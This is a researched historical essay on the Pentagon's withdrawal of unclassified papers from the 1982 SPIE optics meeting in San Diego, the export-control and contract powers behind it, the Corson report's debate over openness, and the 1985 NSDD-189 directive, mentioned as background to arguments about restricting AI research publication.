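# The 1982 SPIE paper withdrawals and restrictions on publishing AI research

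## How the US government could restrict unclassified research in 1982

In August 1982, the US Defense Department got well over a hundred unclassified papers withdrawn from an optics meeting in San Diego because Soviet scientists and other foreigners would be in the audience. The Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers (SPIE) ran the meeting. People still cite the episode, lately in arguments over restricting the publication of AI research, because the papers were unclassified and because the dispute that followed led to NSDD-189, President Reagan's 1985 directive on keeping fundamental research open.

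The government had three legal powers to stop such a paper: classification, export control and the terms of a research contract. The main contemporary guide to these powers is the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), known as the Corson report after the physicist Dale Corson, who chaired the panel that wrote it. Officials also had softer tools, mainly visa restrictions and voluntary agreements.

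### Classification

Classified information is formally marked as secret, and only people with clearance may see it. The rules in force came from Executive Order 12356, *National Security Information*, which President Reagan signed in April 1982. About 7,000 officials could make the initial decision to classify information, and only if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security.

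The power to classify covered information that the government owned, controlled or had paid someone to produce. Basic research with no clear relation to national security was exempt. The government therefore mostly could not classify privately funded research, although separate statutes covered nuclear data and patent applications. Reagan's order had dropped a Carter-era safeguard for private research, and Relyea (1982), in *National Security Controls and Scientific Information*, suggested that an official might now try to classify data that needs an export licence, since such data is arguably "under the control" of the government. He doubted this would work, given the constitutional obstacles.

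Classification rules applied to everyone, including Americans, and several statutes set severe penalties for mishandling secrets. But Pierce (1984) points out in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the espionage laws applied only to classified information and only after publication.

### Export control

Two sets of export regulations applied to unclassified information. The Commerce Department administered the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which covered goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administered the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which covered weapons and related technical data. The Defense Department had an important role in both.

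"Technical data" under the EAR meant information that someone could use to design, make or rebuild articles or materials. The articles themselves did not have to be on Commerce's control list, according to Cinquegrana and Shepherd's *The Current Legal Basis for Controls on the "Export" of Technical Information* (1984). Read literally, this definition covers most of engineering. "General licenses" kept the system workable. Despite the name, they were exemptions that nobody had to apply for. One covered published data, data released at "open conferences", ordinary academic teaching, and science with no direct and significant bearing on industrial processes. A second allowed most nonmilitary industrial know-how to go to non-communist countries. Other exports needed a "validated license", a document authorizing one specific transfer. For certain willful violations, an individual faced a fine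 of up to $250,000 and ten years in prison, and a company faced a fine of up to $1 million or five times the value of the export, whichever was greater. Officials could also impose civil penalties of up to $100,000 without showing willfulness, and they used administrative penalties far more often than prosecution.

ITAR covered less but was stricter. It applied to the Munitions List, 22 categories of mostly military items, and to technical data about them. It also covered any technology that advanced the state of the art in an area of "significant military applicability". Except for Canada, the destination made little difference, so sharing data with a British listener raised much the same licensing question as sharing it with a Soviet one. The only exemption of much use to scientists was for data already published, and there was none for open conferences. Pierce gives the maximum penalty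 for a willful violation as $100,000 and two years in prison. The State Department could refuse a licence without a court order, and applicants could appeal only within the department.

Neither office handled much university work. State's Office of Munitions Control processed 35,800 applications in fiscal 1981, and its officials guessed that at most five to ten a year involved university work.

### Contract terms

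The government's remaining power was over research it funded. A funding agency could write a research contract that required prepublication review, in which the agency sees a paper before anyone publishes or presents it. The requirement covered all work the contract paid for, whether or not a foreigner would hear it. Breaking it was not in itself a crime, but the penalty was presumably losing the contract, and perhaps the next one.

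In January 1982 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed using such clauses in university research. The project manager and the university would decide when they made the contract whether the restriction applied. If it did, the Defense Department would have 30 to 60 days to object to a paper. If it objected, the author would have to change the text or seek an export licence. The National Academies called this a significant extension of export control, since it would restrict even domestic publication. The constitutional limits on export licensing applied with less force to these clauses, because the government was paying for the research and the researcher had agreed to the restriction beforehand.

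### How a talk could count as an export

Suppose an engineer plans to describe an unclassified, unpublished result about a weapon component at a session that a Soviet physicist has registered to attend. Under ITAR, the reasoning was as follows.

1. The result is technical data, because someone could use it to design or produce an item on the Munitions List.
2. Telling it to a foreign national inside the United States is an export. The definition of "export" expressly included "participation in briefings and symposia".
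3. The export needs a State Department licence unless the data is already in published form. A talk on new results usually comes before the printed paper, so the exemption fails.
4. Giving the talk without a licence is a violation, and a crime if willful.

The regulation's text, which Pierce quotes, puts the wording about symposia under "export", whereas Wallerstein (1982), in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, puts it under "technical data".

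The EAR added the condition that the speaker know or intend that the data would leave the country. It was unclear how sure the speaker had to be. Government lawyers asked Commerce about this in the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981), which discussed a redraft of the rules. They had heard informally that knowing foreigners were in the audience might be enough.

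Speakers at open conferences were exempt from the restrictions, but the Commerce Department read this exemption narrowly. Physics Today reported in June 1981 that a meeting was open if anyone could attend and the material had appeared or would appear in the open literature. In the autumn of 1980, FBI agents questioned two organisers of the American Vacuum Society's national symposium to find out whether it qualified. The symposium went ahead because it was one of the few meetings for which the society published proceedings. Organisers were liable along with speakers, and John Vossen, a past president of the society, complained that societies would have to act "as cops and censors".

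In a 1980 policy statement on cryptology, which Cinquegrana and Shepherd describe, the State Department held that presentations disclosing technical data to foreigners needed its approval but that publication in the United States did not. An author could therefore publish a result in an American journal, which foreign governments could buy, and still need approval to present it to an audience that included foreigners.

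Most of this probably would not have survived in court. American courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication, is unconstitutional, and a rule requiring a licence for speech acts as a prior restraint. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a case about a firm that gave aerospace know-how to a French company without a licence, a federal appeals court upheld ITAR by reading it narrowly. It held that the rules covered only data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the Munitions List. When the data also had peaceful uses, the rules applied only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, of the military use.

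The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) adopted that reasoning. It concluded that the government could require a license from people who help a foreign enterprise acquire arms technology, and probably from people who use technical data to promote a sale. In general, the government could not require one from a speaker with no foreign connection, such as a university lecturer, merely because a listener might take the information abroad. Four weeks later, the Justice Department told the Commerce Department that the government could not bar a scientist in advance from telling colleagues, some of them foreign, about an experiment with a high-technology use.

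However, these opinions were about draft rules, and the old ITAR wording was still in the federal regulations in 1983. A speaker who got a warning shortly before a conference had to weigh a good constitutional argument against the chance of prison.

### Why officials tightened enforcement

For most of the 1970s, US policy had favored trade and scientific exchange with communist countries. Congress had encouraged such trade in the Export Administration Act of 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union concluded eleven agreements on science and technology between 1972 and 1974.

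The Bucy report of 1976 argued for a different kind of control. The report came from a Defense Science Board task force on technology exports, chaired by J. Fred Bucy, president of Texas Instruments. It argued that, apart from technologies of direct military value, officials should worry less about products and more about design and manufacturing know-how, because a buyer who learns how to build a machine can keep building more. It recommended that the government refuse exports that would give the receiving country a revolutionary advance and be more lenient about those that would give it an evolutionary one.

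The Defense Department adopted this as policy in 1977. Two years later Congress wrote it into the Export Administration Act of 1979 and told the Secretary of Defense to draw up a Militarily Critical Technologies List. The list ran to many hundreds of pages and was classified, although the department published a table of contents. For gas lasers, Physics Today reported, it included mirror coating, the chemical cleaning of components and design techniques for electrodes and power supplies. Much of the technology on the list had substantial civilian uses, and in 1982 it was still unclear how the government would turn the list into workable licensing rules. Unlike a machine tool, know-how can be passed on in conversation, so a policy of controlling it was always likely to extend to scientific meetings.

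After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter imposed grain and technology embargoes. Wallerstein writes that from early 1980 the government stepped up its efforts to keep unclassified technical information from foreign nationals. In *Soviet Military Power* (1981), Reagan's Defense Department blamed scientific exchanges, conferences and journal articles for losses of technology. William Carey, who ran the American Association for the Advancement of Science, replied that the same openness had helped to produce the American lead.

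On 7 January 1982 Admiral Bobby Inman, deputy director of the CIA, made the argument at that association's annual meeting, in a speech that Corson later credited with starting widespread discussion. Inman suggested that peer reviewers consider whether research could harm the nation, once before it began and again before publication. According to Relyea, his examples were computer hardware and software, electronics, lasers, crop projections and manufacturing processes. The review would be voluntary, but Inman warned that if scientists did not cooperate, public outrage over a "hemorrhage of the country's technology" would lead to laws restricting publication.

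Enforcement was also becoming stricter. On 6 August 1982, less than three weeks before the San Diego meeting, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to vigorously pursue cases of technology transfer to the Soviet bloc and to seek press coverage to deter others. Relyea thought the likely motive was Reagan's embargo on equipment for a gas pipeline, which was unrelated to conferences.

### Earlier cases

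Inman's proposal resembled a scheme already used in cryptography. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at a coming symposium might violate arms export law. He wrote on his own initiative, according to a Senate committee. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would back them legally.

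Inman, then head of the NSA, asked for a dialogue with academics. This led to a study group, which recommended in 1981 that authors send manuscripts to the agency when they submit them to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes or a delay, and an author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee. Nobody had to take part or comply. The group's one dissenter, the computer scientist George Davida, feared this would be a first step towards compulsory review. He had some reason to, because in 1978 the Patent Office had put a secrecy order on his encryption device, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, before lifting it within months.

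Accounts of the results conflict. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counted about 46 papers submitted to the NSA, which thought two were sensitive and reached agreement in both cases. Pierce called the scheme a failure and quoted a judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 suggests some participation, though many may have come from M.I.T., which already sent the NSA its cryptography papers routinely. Wallerstein also doubted that the model would work easily in other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers and one agency that understood their work, and in most fields the government would find it much harder to judge a single paper.

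The government restricted two meetings in February 1980 without any such bargaining. Days before a small American Vacuum Society conference on bubble memory, a way of storing data in tiny magnetic regions, the Commerce Department warned that oral exchanges with foreigners were exports. The society withdrew its invitations to participants from Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union. Chinese scientists could come if they signed a promise not to pass on what they learned to nationals of 18 countries, including China. Later that month the State Department kept Soviet scientists away from a conference on lasers and fusion, partly because of the equipment on display and partly because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Wallerstein counts eight excluded scientists and Relyea counts nine.

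Universities resisted more openly over the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme, a Defense Department effort to develop faster chips. In December 1980 its director raised the possibility of using ITAR and the EAR to control unclassified results, and suggested limiting department-funded projects to citizens and immigrants. Five university presidents, among them those of Stanford and M.I.T., answered that the only realistic way to contain the research was to classify the whole programme, which they thought would defeat its purpose. In response the Defense Science Board convened a task force on VHSIC under the former Pentagon research chief William Perry, which proposed a graded scheme:

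- no controls on basic research
- the EAR for research with commercial proprietary value
- ITAR for dual-use research of distinct military sensitivity
- classification for technology with only a defence use

In May 1982 two VHSIC papers were dropped from the programme of an Electrochemical Society meeting in Toronto because they were judged too sensitive for foreigners to hear.

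## What happened at the San Diego meeting

SPIE's 26th annual international technical symposium opened in San Diego on Sunday 22 August 1982. The Materials Research Society, which supported the meeting, listed 18 technical conferences, 24 tutorials and more than 150 exhibitors in its notice *Conference on Optics*. Science News' *'Remote Censoring'* (1982) reported that scientists came from 30 countries. Four of them were Russian, according to Ackland and Atlas's Chicago Tribune article *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (1982), which drew on interviews with Defense Department officials.

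### The sequence of events

All the disputed papers came from work under Defense Department contracts, and the authors were supposed to clear them with the department first. James Freeman, a department spokesman, told Science News that many authors submitted their papers only two or three weeks before they were due to speak. That was less than the 30 to 60 days the Defense Science Board task force had wanted for a review.

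Wallerstein writes that many researchers learned less than ten days before the meeting that the department was blocking their talks because of national security and the presence of Soviet and other foreign scientists. Corson, in *What price security?* (1983), also dates the withdrawals to several days before the meeting. But Science News reported within two weeks of the meeting that most of the affected scientists found out only when they arrived. Both accounts could be true if the notices went to employers or contract offices and missed people who were already travelling, though none of these sources shows where the notices went.

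The Commerce Department separately warned the organisers by telegram that any presentation of "strategic" information might violate its export rules. It sent the telegram around midnight on Saturday 21 August, hours before the meeting was due to start.

Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* (1983) is the only source for what happened the following morning. It reports that several Defense Department representatives called participants one by one to a hotel room and asked whether a Defense agency had sponsored the work and whether the paper had clearance. The article appeared ten months later and named nobody who was in the room, so these details are less certain than those of the telegram. If the account is right, anyone who said their work was sponsored but their paper had no clearance was admitting to skipping a required step, and perhaps to being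 about to export technical data without a licence.

Officials had kept Soviet scientists away from the 1980 laser and fusion conference. Soviet scientists did attend the San Diego meeting, but the papers were withdrawn, so nobody in the audience, including the Americans, could hear the talks.

### How many papers

The published counts differ by almost a factor of two. Three sources besides those above give a number. IEEE Spectrum's *News from Washington* (1982) attributed its account to a Defense Department official. Hilts (1982) gave the highest figure in *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks*, a Washington Post article about the Corson report. Science for Peace's *Classified Scientific Research*, a Canadian newsletter item, repeated an Associated Press count.

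| Source | Date | Papers withdrawn | Total papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science News | 4 September 1982 | about 100 | not given |
| Ackland and Atlas | 28 September 1982 | more than 90 | some 500 |
| Wallerstein, in the Corson report | 30 September 1982 | over 150 | 626 |
| Hilts | 1 October 1982 | more than 170 | not given |
| IEEE Spectrum | October 1982 | about 100 | not given |
| Corson | February 1983 | nearly 150 | not given |
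| Physics Today | June 1983 | more than 150 | 626 |
| Science for Peace | undated | 100 | 700 |

The best-supported figure for the withdrawals is a little over 150 of 626 papers, or about a quarter of the programme. It comes with an exact total, and Corson's own "nearly 150" is close to it. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Physics Today gives the same two numbers as Wallerstein and may have taken them from him, and Wallerstein warned that he had not been able to check the details of every event he listed.

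The lower counts may be early ones. Wallerstein writes that over 150 papers were "ultimately" withdrawn, which would fit if the department first stopped about 100 and other authors pulled out after seeing the telegram or visiting the hotel room. The Tribune's total of some 500 might then be roughly the number of talks that went ahead, since 626 minus 150 is 476. This is a guess, and Corson's account weighs against it, because he says the Pentagon removed nearly 150 papers before the meeting began. Nothing in these sources explains the figure of more than 170.

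### How far the withdrawals were forced

The accounts also differ on what the department did to the authors, and individual cases varied. Wallerstein wrote that it "blocked" the talks, and Hilts wrote that the papers "were censored", while department officials told Science News that they had requested the withdrawals.

Hajime Sakai's case comes closest to compulsion. Sakai, a University of Massachusetts physicist who did government-funded research on the atmosphere, was due to present two papers. According to Ackland and Atlas, Defense Department officials ordered him at the last minute not to present them. "Ordered" is the reporters' word, and they do not say what legal power the officials relied on.

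"They never actually asked me to withdraw my presentations," an engineer from an industrial laboratory told Physics Today, but the thought of the penalties for breaking export control law was frightening enough. The threat of prison was also more credible than a few years earlier because of the Justice Department's instruction to prosecutors that month, though the engineer may not have known about it.

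Joseph Yaver, SPIE's executive director, gave a more bureaucratic explanation, saying that the authors had not fully completed the required clearance procedures and that letting the papers go ahead in those circumstances was not in the national interest. On this account, the department was enforcing a condition of its funding. Freeman instead said that most of the papers needed a munitions licence under export law. Only the licence requirement depended on foreigners being in the audience. Because the State Department issued munitions licences, the Defense Department could say that a paper needed one but could not formally grant or refuse it.

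The Commerce Department said it had not forced anyone to do anything. Henry Mitman, of its export office, said that the telegram simply alerted the organisers to the regulations and asked them to make sure they complied, which was the department's normal practice. Many of the scientists at the meeting took the telegram as intimidation. Their reading is understandable given the timing, since nobody could have obtained legal advice or a licence between midnight on Saturday and the meeting's opening on Sunday.

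The telegram may also have had little legal basis. The EAR exempted open conferences whose material would be published, and SPIE published proceedings, so it had a reasonable claim to the exemption. ITAR had no such exemption, so Freeman's claim about munitions licences mattered more than the telegram. But in 1981 the Justice Department had doubted that the government could require licences for ordinary scientific talks, even under ITAR. Physics Today reported in June 1983 that nobody had yet taken legal action against either set of regulations on free-speech grounds.

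"Forced" is a fair description of what happened to Sakai, if the Tribune's account is correct, but it is too strong for the engineer, who made a choice under threat. No source reports how many of the roughly 150 papers fell into each group. For people who depended on defence contracts, the difference between a request and an order may have been small. Corson made this point about contract reviews in general, noting that the government can classify the work or cancel the contract even when a researcher keeps the right to publish.

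### The Pentagon's case

Freeman defended the department by saying it had determined that ITAR covered most of the withdrawn papers, because the information in them would have helped someone to design and develop equipment on the Munitions List. Presenting them to an audience that included Soviet and Eastern European participants therefore required a licence. He said the department had acted so late because authors had sent in their papers at the last moment and contractors were "not as careful as they should have been" in recognising what was sensitive.

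The complaint about contractors probably has some merit, since Yaver also said that the clearances were incomplete. But lateness does not explain why the department objected to so many papers. Another Defense Department official, closely involved in the matter, told Science News anonymously that the action was a "step-up" in enforcement. The official attributed it to growing concern at the CIA and elsewhere about Soviet acquisition of Western technology, and to the Reagan administration's attitude to releasing scientific information. A later case also suggests that some papers would have been blocked even with more time for review. A civilian Army scientist submitted a paper on fibre optics in missiles about four months before a joint meeting of two other societies in New Orleans in February 1983. The Army command that reviewed it still labelled the subject sensitive and subject to export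 control, and the author withdrew.

Stephen Bryen, the deputy assistant secretary of defense for trade and security policy, told Ackland and Atlas that people in the department felt "a significant security disaster was averted". Officials said that the four Russians could have picked up valuable information about weapons systems and advanced instruments that combined optics with computers. They also rejected many authors' argument that the papers were basic research.

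Bryen gave no public details that would let an outsider check this. According to *Controls on Sensitive Research*, a later Defense Department report said that the Soviets themselves credited some 35 targeted conferences in the late 1970s and early 1980s with saving their military research about 100 person-years of work. That averages roughly three person-years per conference. Such a saving would justify the price of four plane tickets, and one unusually rich meeting could have been worth far more than the average, but a typical conference does not look like a potential disaster on this estimate.

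Science News described the content of only one withdrawn paper, which shows what worried the reviewers. The paper dealt with small deformable mirrors, whose surfaces can change shape to correct distortions in a beam of light. Engineers would use them to build mirrors three to five metres across that could send a laser beam up to a satellite and from there down to a submerged submarine. A submarine that can receive messages at depth does not have to risk detection by coming near the surface. A CIA table from April 1982, which Corson reprinted in adapted form, listed special mirrors and mirror technology suitable for future laser weapons among the things the Soviet Union had already obtained from the West.

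One of the officials who had reviewed the paper told Science News that the Soviets did not send "a bunch of dummies" to technical meetings, and asked, "why help them out?" That reasoning could justify withholding almost any competent engineering paper, since almost any would help a rival a little. The anonymous official said the department was concerned about systems that might be three to five years away, or longer, and that people were starting to ask what could help a potential enemy develop weapons. Classification had a stricter test, which required a reasonable expectation of damage to national security. Because the department had paid for the mirror research, it could have classified the work if it met that test, but Science News reported that nobody had judged any of the withdrawn papers sensitive enough in weapons terms to classify. The reviewers may have noticed the problem only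 when the papers arrived in August, and the mirror paper may also have failed the stricter test.

Sakai defended his papers by saying that everything in them "was available in open literature or developed as the result of our experiment", which means that some of the material was new. If ITAR applied to his subject at all, its exemption for published data would not have covered the new results. His stronger argument was that his university required all research results to circulate freely, so he could not have accepted a classified project. He had no reason to expect that the government would treat an unclassified study of the atmosphere as a weapons export. The Tribune does not report what the department thought was dangerous in his two papers, so it is hard to judge whether the department had a case.

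### Reactions and the later clearance of papers

Yaver said he was surprised by the number of papers and by how quickly the government had acted. He called the situation "totally beyond the control of the society" and expressed regret to those who had missed the information. He did not condemn the department, and said SPIE would work with the government to prevent anything similar from happening again. Tighter export enforcement had already affected SPIE once that year, when the Customs Service held up a shipment to Japan of proceedings from an earlier symposium.

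The White House science adviser, George Keyworth, seems to have had no part in the decision. Shortly after the meeting, his spokesman told Science News that Keyworth "hadn't heard anything about" it. Keyworth later called the incident "both unfortunate and ill-timed", in a remark that Physics Today quoted, and added that legitimate concern about technology transfer had to be reconciled with the free pursuit of research. This was milder than scientists' criticism, but it was still a public criticism of the Pentagon from inside the administration, and it seems inconsistent with Bryen's account of an averted disaster.

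In February 1983, Corson wrote that many of the papers now seemed likely to be cleared by the department and published in the proceedings. He gave no number and was describing an expectation, so the share that SPIE eventually printed remains uncertain. He also didn't say whether authors had to cut anything first. If they did, the review may have protected some sensitive details while delaying publication by a few months. If the papers were printed unchanged, the department had kept four Soviet visitors from hearing material in August that others in the Soviet Union could later read in the proceedings.

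## The argument over openness and the 1985 directive

The argument over cases like San Diego began months before the meeting. In March 1982, talks between the National Academies and the Defense Department led to the Corson panel, which the department helped to pay for. Its 19 members included a former director of the NSA, the former Pentagon research chief William Perry, and several university presidents and technology executives. All of them had clearance for secret briefings, and six with the highest clearance met intelligence officials twice more, in May and June. The panel finished its deliberations before the San Diego withdrawals, so its report was not a response to them, though it came out only five weeks later. The National Academies described the withdrawals in a footnote to the report's introduction.

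The case for control depends on three premises: that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from Western technology, that open scientific exchange was an important channel for that technology, and that restrictions would close this channel without unacceptable harm.

### Soviet gains from Western technology

Hardly anyone disputed that the Soviet Union was gaining from Western technology. The panel called the problem substantial and serious. The National Academies saw no reason to doubt that the technology had improved Soviet weapons, helped Soviet engineers counter Western ones and saved the Soviet Union hundreds of millions of dollars in research.

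The Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) reported that the Soviet Military Industrial Commission (VPK), which coordinated weapons development, issued more than 3,500 requests a year for particular Western hardware or documents in the early 1980s. It also reported that Soviet collectors filled about a third of these requests each year, and that more than 5,000 military research projects a year benefited.

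It was less clear how well the Soviet Union could use what it collected. The panel found the evidence fragmentary and conflicting. Soviet weapons designers had weak incentives to innovate, and secrecy kept them apart from the scientists most likely to understand a foreign result. The department replied in 1985 that the Soviet ability to absorb Western technology was far greater than anyone had believed. By its own count, however, military researchers used about half of the hardware that arrived each year and only a fifth of the 100,000 documents. A fifth is still 20,000 documents a year, but the difference suggests that documents were harder to exploit than hardware.

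### Open science as a channel

The panel and the department disagreed most about how much open science contributed to the losses. The National Academies panel reported that nobody had shown it a documented case in which open scientific communication led directly to a critical loss. The six members with the highest clearance went further in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982), writing that every militarily important loss the agencies had specifically traced had occurred outside universities and outside free communication.

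This finding deserves some weight because the six had access to the most secret evidence. But the agencies had concentrated on espionage and smuggling and had hardly looked for other losses. The interagency committee on the whole problem received its assignment only in late 1981. To prove a loss, an analyst would have to trace information from an American laboratory to a Soviet collector and then into a particular weapon, which is harder to do for an idea from a lecture than for a stolen machine.

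Some of the agencies' evidence of abuse by Soviet visitors was weak. It included spending too long in the library, and Deutch and colleagues remarked that most American researchers would look suspicious by that standard.

Both sides could cite figures from Inman (1982), *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that May. He attributed about 70 percent of militarily useful acquisitions to Soviet and East European intelligence services and only "a small percentage" to direct exchanges by scientists and students. These figures classify acquisitions by who collected them, not by where the information was exposed. The intelligence services also collected openly, so a KGB officer taking notes at a public conference would presumably count towards the 70 percent.

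The panel agreed with the Bucy report that manufacturing know-how needed the most protection. Its better argument was that people rarely pass on such know-how in a paper or a short conversation, and that a visitor usually acquires it by working alongside a research team for a long time. If so, the government should have worried more about long laboratory visits than about four Russians in an audience.

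The department answered that Soviet planners themselves valued conferences. According to *Controls on Sensitive Research*, the VPK chose particular conferences in advance as sources, and American intelligence agencies believed that many, perhaps most, of the roughly 2,000 Soviet bloc scientists and engineers who made professional visits each year were trying to fill its requests. This evidence, together with the Soviet estimate of 100 person-years saved at some 35 conferences, is better than what the panel had seen in 1982 and makes it hard to argue that conferences gave away nothing of military use.

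This does not show that open meetings were a major channel. The Department of Defense judged that about 76 percent of the most significant acquisitions were probably already classified, embargoed or under some other Western control. By that estimate, uncontrolled science could account for at most a quarter of them, though speakers may also have disclosed controlled material at open meetings, as the department believed had happened in San Diego. A later National Academies study named espionage, illegal diversion of goods and legal sales as the three primary channels.

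### The cost of closing it

The panel doubted that controls could keep a technology from the Soviet Union for long. The United States had a monopoly on only a fraction of technology, and countries such as Sweden and Switzerland did not belong to COCOM, the informal group through which Western governments coordinated export controls. Other scientists would eventually make the same discoveries. The panel thought the most important fact about a technology was probably that it existed. For example, once the atomic bomb had been used, every physicist knew that one could be built.

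The panel weighed this limited benefit against several drawbacks of restriction. Fewer experts would check each result for errors, firms would learn of new work later, and the best researchers and students might avoid restricted fields, including those that mattered most to the military. Its main example of the value of openness was the transistor. The free circulation of information about it in the early 1950s had greatly stimulated the American electronics and computer industries.

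*Putting Science in the Dark*, a 1985 Los Angeles Times editorial, quoted a similar comparison by the physicist Edward Teller, a strong supporter of the Pentagon. Teller said the Soviets had pulled ahead in nuclear weapons, where American secrecy was greatest, while the United States led in electronics, where there was little secrecy. But electronics also had an enormous civilian market, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of secrecy. Neither Teller nor the panel measured how much restrictions slowed research.

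The panel called its alternative "security by accomplishment". The United States would accept that its adversaries learned of new results and rely on using those results sooner. In a footnote, the panel mentioned an argument that the Soviet Union might put some new technologies into service sooner because it redesigned its weapons more often. The panel had not been able to look into this, which was a serious gap because the whole strategy depended on American industry being faster.

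The department thought that denying Western technology to the Soviet Union would work. In 1985 it wrote that Soviet industry depended on the West for innovation and could not reduce that dependence without falling further behind. But it listed "excessive secrecy" and isolation from the West among the causes, which is close to the panel's argument about what controls would do to American science.

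### Universities and defence contractors

The panel's conclusions were mainly about universities, but most of the San Diego papers came from government employees or from work the Defense Department had funded, some of it in industry. The panel treated universities separately for two reasons. They train students through research, so damage to research also damages the education of future scientists, and they had never set up broad controls on access to information. Neither reason applies to defence contractors, which already have to guard proprietary and classified work. The panel found that private industry generally accepted restrictions on technologies formally controlled under defence contracts. Inman expected contractors to be among the main Soviet targets.

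The recommendation to leave nearly all university research unrestricted therefore does not apply to most of the San Diego programme. The evidence about how losses occurred is still partly relevant, because none of the traced losses came through free communication, which includes a contractor's talk at an open meeting. But a contractor's paper is more likely than a university paper to contain the production detail that the panel wanted to protect.

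Corson wrote in 1983 that much of the report applied equally to basic industrial research, and that the EAR and ITAR should treat university and industrial laboratories exactly alike. He conceded that the panel had not addressed some important questions about industry, such as how a multinational company should communicate with its foreign laboratories. Sakai, the university physicist whom officials reportedly ordered not to speak, had the strongest case for protection under the report.

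### The gray area

Between open and classified work the panel saw a few "gray areas", such as part of microelectronics, where discoveries quickly became products. It recommended no restrictions of any kind on university research, basic or applied, unless the work involved a technology that met all four of these criteria in the National Academies report:

- The technology is advancing fast, and basic science in the field soon finds practical application.
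- It has clear and direct military uses, or it is dual-use and the work involves manufacturing processes or other production methods.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly nations that could also be the source have control systems as secure as the American one.

The panel gave two examples that did not meet its criteria. Research on monoclonal antibodies was moving quickly but offered no significant military advance. Aerodynamic design had obvious military importance, but the science changed too slowly to give anyone a near-term advantage.

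The panel would allow two restrictions on research that met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, provided they were written into the research contract beforehand. The government could bar nationals of particular countries from working directly on the project, and it could require the author to send a manuscript to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time. The agency could ask for changes within 60 days but could not order them. This was much weaker than the binding review that the Defense Science Board task force had proposed. The panel also wanted the government to keep a regular count of the restrictions it imposed, and it opposed applying the EAR or ITAR to government-funded university research in the gray area.

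The San Diego paper on deformable mirrors shows how these criteria might work, assuming it came from a university. Science News did not report where its author worked. The military application is clear, since the mirrors would help send laser messages to submerged submarines. The time from science to application seems less clearly short, because the system also needed much larger mirrors and a satellite, and the department was generally concerned with weapons perhaps three to five years away or more.

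That timetable also makes a significant near-term advantage for the Soviet Union less likely, as does Soviet collectors' earlier success in obtaining some laser mirror technology. It is unclear whether the United States was the only source. The CIA's list of acquisitions gave the source as the West as a whole, and in 1985 the Department of Defense ranked the Soviets among the world's leaders in some areas of laser research.

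Because a technology has to meet all four criteria, the paper would probably have gone ahead without restriction. A reviewer who had read it might disagree, especially if it explained how to manufacture the mirrors. But even if the technology met all four, the panel's remedy was a comment period agreed in the contract, after which the author could still publish. If the work would demonstrably lead to a military product soon, the government should have considered classifying it. The panel's scheme did not provide for stopping an unclassified talk days beforehand.

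### Reviews and withdrawals after 1982

The Defense Department adopted part of this approach before the report came out. On 21 September 1982 Richard DeLauer, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told the armed services that all new and renewed contracts and grants for basic research must require the researcher to submit a prepublication copy of any paper. He wrote that the review was "for comment and not for approval". As the panel wished, his memorandum gave the department no veto, but it applied to all the department's basic research, while the panel would have required review only in gray areas.

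Corson suspected that officials were moving to restrict basic research in other ways, and that the people writing the contracts would add unnecessary restrictions to protect themselves. He thought somebody in the Pentagon had been overzealous in the San Diego case, and wrote, "I don't know how to protect against Pentagon intervention."

In November 1982 the Pentagon also had several papers on blue-green lasers removed from an Optical Society of America meeting in Tucson. The following month it set up a panel on technology transfer and planned a subpanel to settle disputes over papers. Stephen Bryen, who had said that a disaster was averted at San Diego, was to lead the subpanel.

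The Optical Society and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had planned a session with three experts on military uses of optical fibres for a meeting in New Orleans in February 1983. After an Army reviewer objected to one paper, its author withdrew, the other speakers also withdrew, and the organisers cancelled the session. According to *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology*, Hughes Aircraft displayed an optical-fibre guidance system that could be used in an antitank missile in the exhibition hall throughout the meeting, and the Army command that had objected to the paper never complained. The contrast makes the review look haphazard, although a paper can explain things that a display cannot.

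The Pentagon intervened again at SPIE's April 1985 meeting in Washington, restricting about 30 papers. It barred some completely and allowed others only if foreign citizens stayed out of the room. The authors had accepted prepublication review as a condition of their defence grants, so the department had a firmer contractual basis than it had shown for many of the San Diego cases. But if any of the papers came from basic research, a review that DeLauer had described as "for comment" had become a review for approval. The Los Angeles Times did not report which budget category the grants came from.

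The San Diego withdrawals had prevented even American specialists from hearing the talks. Closed sessions let those specialists hear a talk, but made the societies responsible for checking who attended. In 1985 the presidents of 12 scientific and engineering societies told Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that their organisations would not sponsor closed or restricted sessions.

### NSDD-189

President Reagan signed NSDD-189 that September. Most sources date it to the 21st, but the abstract of *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives the 27th.

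The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering that researchers normally publish and share widely with other scientists. It distinguished this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results people usually restrict for commercial or security reasons. The definition therefore depends on publishing habits, not on how dangerous a result might be. It is also somewhat circular, since a field where restrictions became normal would no longer count as fundamental research.

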